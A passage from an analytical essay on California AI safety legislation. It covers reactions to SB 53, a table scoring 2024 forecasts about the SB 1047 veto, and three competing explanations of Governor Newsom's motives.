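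The groups behind the bills were similarly diplomatic. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) mentions the veto only to say that Newsom set up his working group after it. In November 2026 Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI said that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the new proposals became law. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, said the report took "the challenge of the moment seriously". Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) relayed both remarks from the governor's office. That office was unlikely to pass on complaints about the 2024 veto, and both speakers still wanted something from Newsom.

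Anthropic moved from cautious support for SB 1047 to asking for more than the bill contained. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing and a power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted this with the company's view in 2024 that the details of such a system still needed years of experiment. In November Anthropic welcomed the new proposals through its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had been one of Newsom's three advisers. In the remarks CalMatters reported, he singled out independent evaluation and did not mention the state's power to order shutdowns.

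Journalists were more willing than participants to attribute the veto to pressure. Broadband Breakfast stated as fact that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 "because of objections from the tech industry". KQED made a related claim about SB 53 in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The committee's list of concessions supports KQED's headline quite well. Broadband Breakfast gave no new evidence for its account of the veto, so its sentence mainly shows that one disputed reading had come to be treated as common knowledge.

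### How the forecasts turned out

By late November 2026, most of the predictions from 2024 had come far enough to judge. No camp did consistently well.

| Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom, as the Los Angeles Times reported | He would work with the legislature in the next session | He did, and signed SB 53 |
| Linklaters | A revised safety bill could reach him and might succeed | Right |
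| A LessWrong post | There might never be another attempt | Wrong within months |
| Alexander | Nothing useful from the committee, but a law by 2027 | Wrong about the committee, right about the law |
| Ball | A drift toward paperwork for everyone who uses AI | Not in that general form, though chatbot companies must now assess risks |
| Ball | Serious work on audits, whistleblowers or transparency would produce something sensible | Largely right, though audits are voluntary |
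| Mowshowitz | More AI laws with more impact than those of 2024 | Probably right |
| Mowshowitz | Probably no bill as light as SB 1047 | Wrong in 2025, but the 2026 proposals are stricter |
| Mowshowitz | An incident might change Newsom's position | It fits what happened in September 2026 |
| Hammond | A broad, union-driven bill as the next attempt | Wrong, since SB 53 covers only frontier developers |
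| Tatiana Rice | Other states would try something similar | Right, since New York and Illinois have laws like SB 53 |

Later events supported Ball's proposal to split SB 1047 into pieces more than they supported his warnings, since a framework for auditors followed SB 53 within a year. But the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53, even after the cuts, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest version.

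Mowshowitz's "own goal" reading is harder to judge. He told opponents that they would miss SB 1047 once they saw what came next. For two years they had no reason to, because SB 53 required much less of them. If the legislature enacts the November proposals, they may face compulsory audits, state-ordered shutdowns and limits on their research. But the break-ins might have led to the same demands even if SB 1047 had been law, so enacting the proposals would not prove that the veto was a mistake for the industry.

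Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits might return under California's next governor. He was too pessimistic about Newsom, who signed the voluntary framework that September and proposed compulsory checks in November. Wiener may still be right that compulsory checks will not become law until the next governor is in office.

### One signature, three explanations

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 fits three accounts of why he vetoed SB 1047. One is that he sincerely wanted more evidence, since he commissioned a report and signed a bill based on it. Another is that he wanted control, which he got through a bill that his own advisers had framed and his staff had helped revise. The third is that he was yielding to the industry, since he waited until the bill no longer contained the audits, shutdown duty and liability that companies had fought. All three could be partly true. Because SB 53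 satisfied the advisers, the governor's office and Anthropic, some people will see it as innocent and others as suspicious.

The most useful evidence comes from points where the advisers and the industry disagreed. The law followed the advisers on whistleblowers and incident reports, although trade groups opposed the bill. But it followed the opponents on outside verification, which the advisers had strongly recommended. Legislators removed the audit requirement even though audits would not have begun until 2030. A governor guided only by the evidence he had asked for should have wanted to keep some version of the requirement.

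But the committee did not say who had asked for that cut. Wiener may have offered it to win votes in the Assembly, in which case it is weak evidence of Newsom's position. Wiener's prediction about the next governor suggests otherwise. He made it when Newsom still had most of a legislative session left, so he apparently did not expect Newsom to sign an audit requirement. That was a guess, though an informed one, since Wiener had negotiated with Newsom's office.

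Dated documents from the summer of 2025 would be better evidence of Newsom's motives than any public statement. If the governor's office sent Wiener a list of amendments that matched the advisers' report, sincere delay would become much more likely. A list that copied the trade groups' letters would suggest pressure. Requests that matched neither, but gave the governor's agencies more influence over the law, would suggest that he mainly wanted control. Early drafts of the veto letter would also show whether the complaint about small models was there from the start or was added after Newsom had decided on the veto.

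It is hard to tell from Newsom's turn toward audits in 2026 which reading of the veto was right, because too many things changed at once. The break-ins gave him the kind of evidence he had said he wanted, but they also alarmed voters shortly before a possible presidential campaign. Anthropic had begun to ask for compulsory testing, and both it and OpenAI had promised to accept outside monitors. Newsom would have become more interested in audits that September whether he was sincere, ambitious or listening to AI companies.

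The proposals for shutdown orders and limits on AI research are more informative, because companies have more to lose from them. So far they have carried little political risk for Newsom, since a governor with two months left can recommend almost anything and leave his successor to deal with the lobbyists. He had the power to call a special session of the legislature and had floated the idea in September. Newsroom America reported that in November AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged him to call one or use his existing powers. Signing a compulsory shutdown law over the companies' objections would be much better evidence of what he believed than anything he wrote in 2024.
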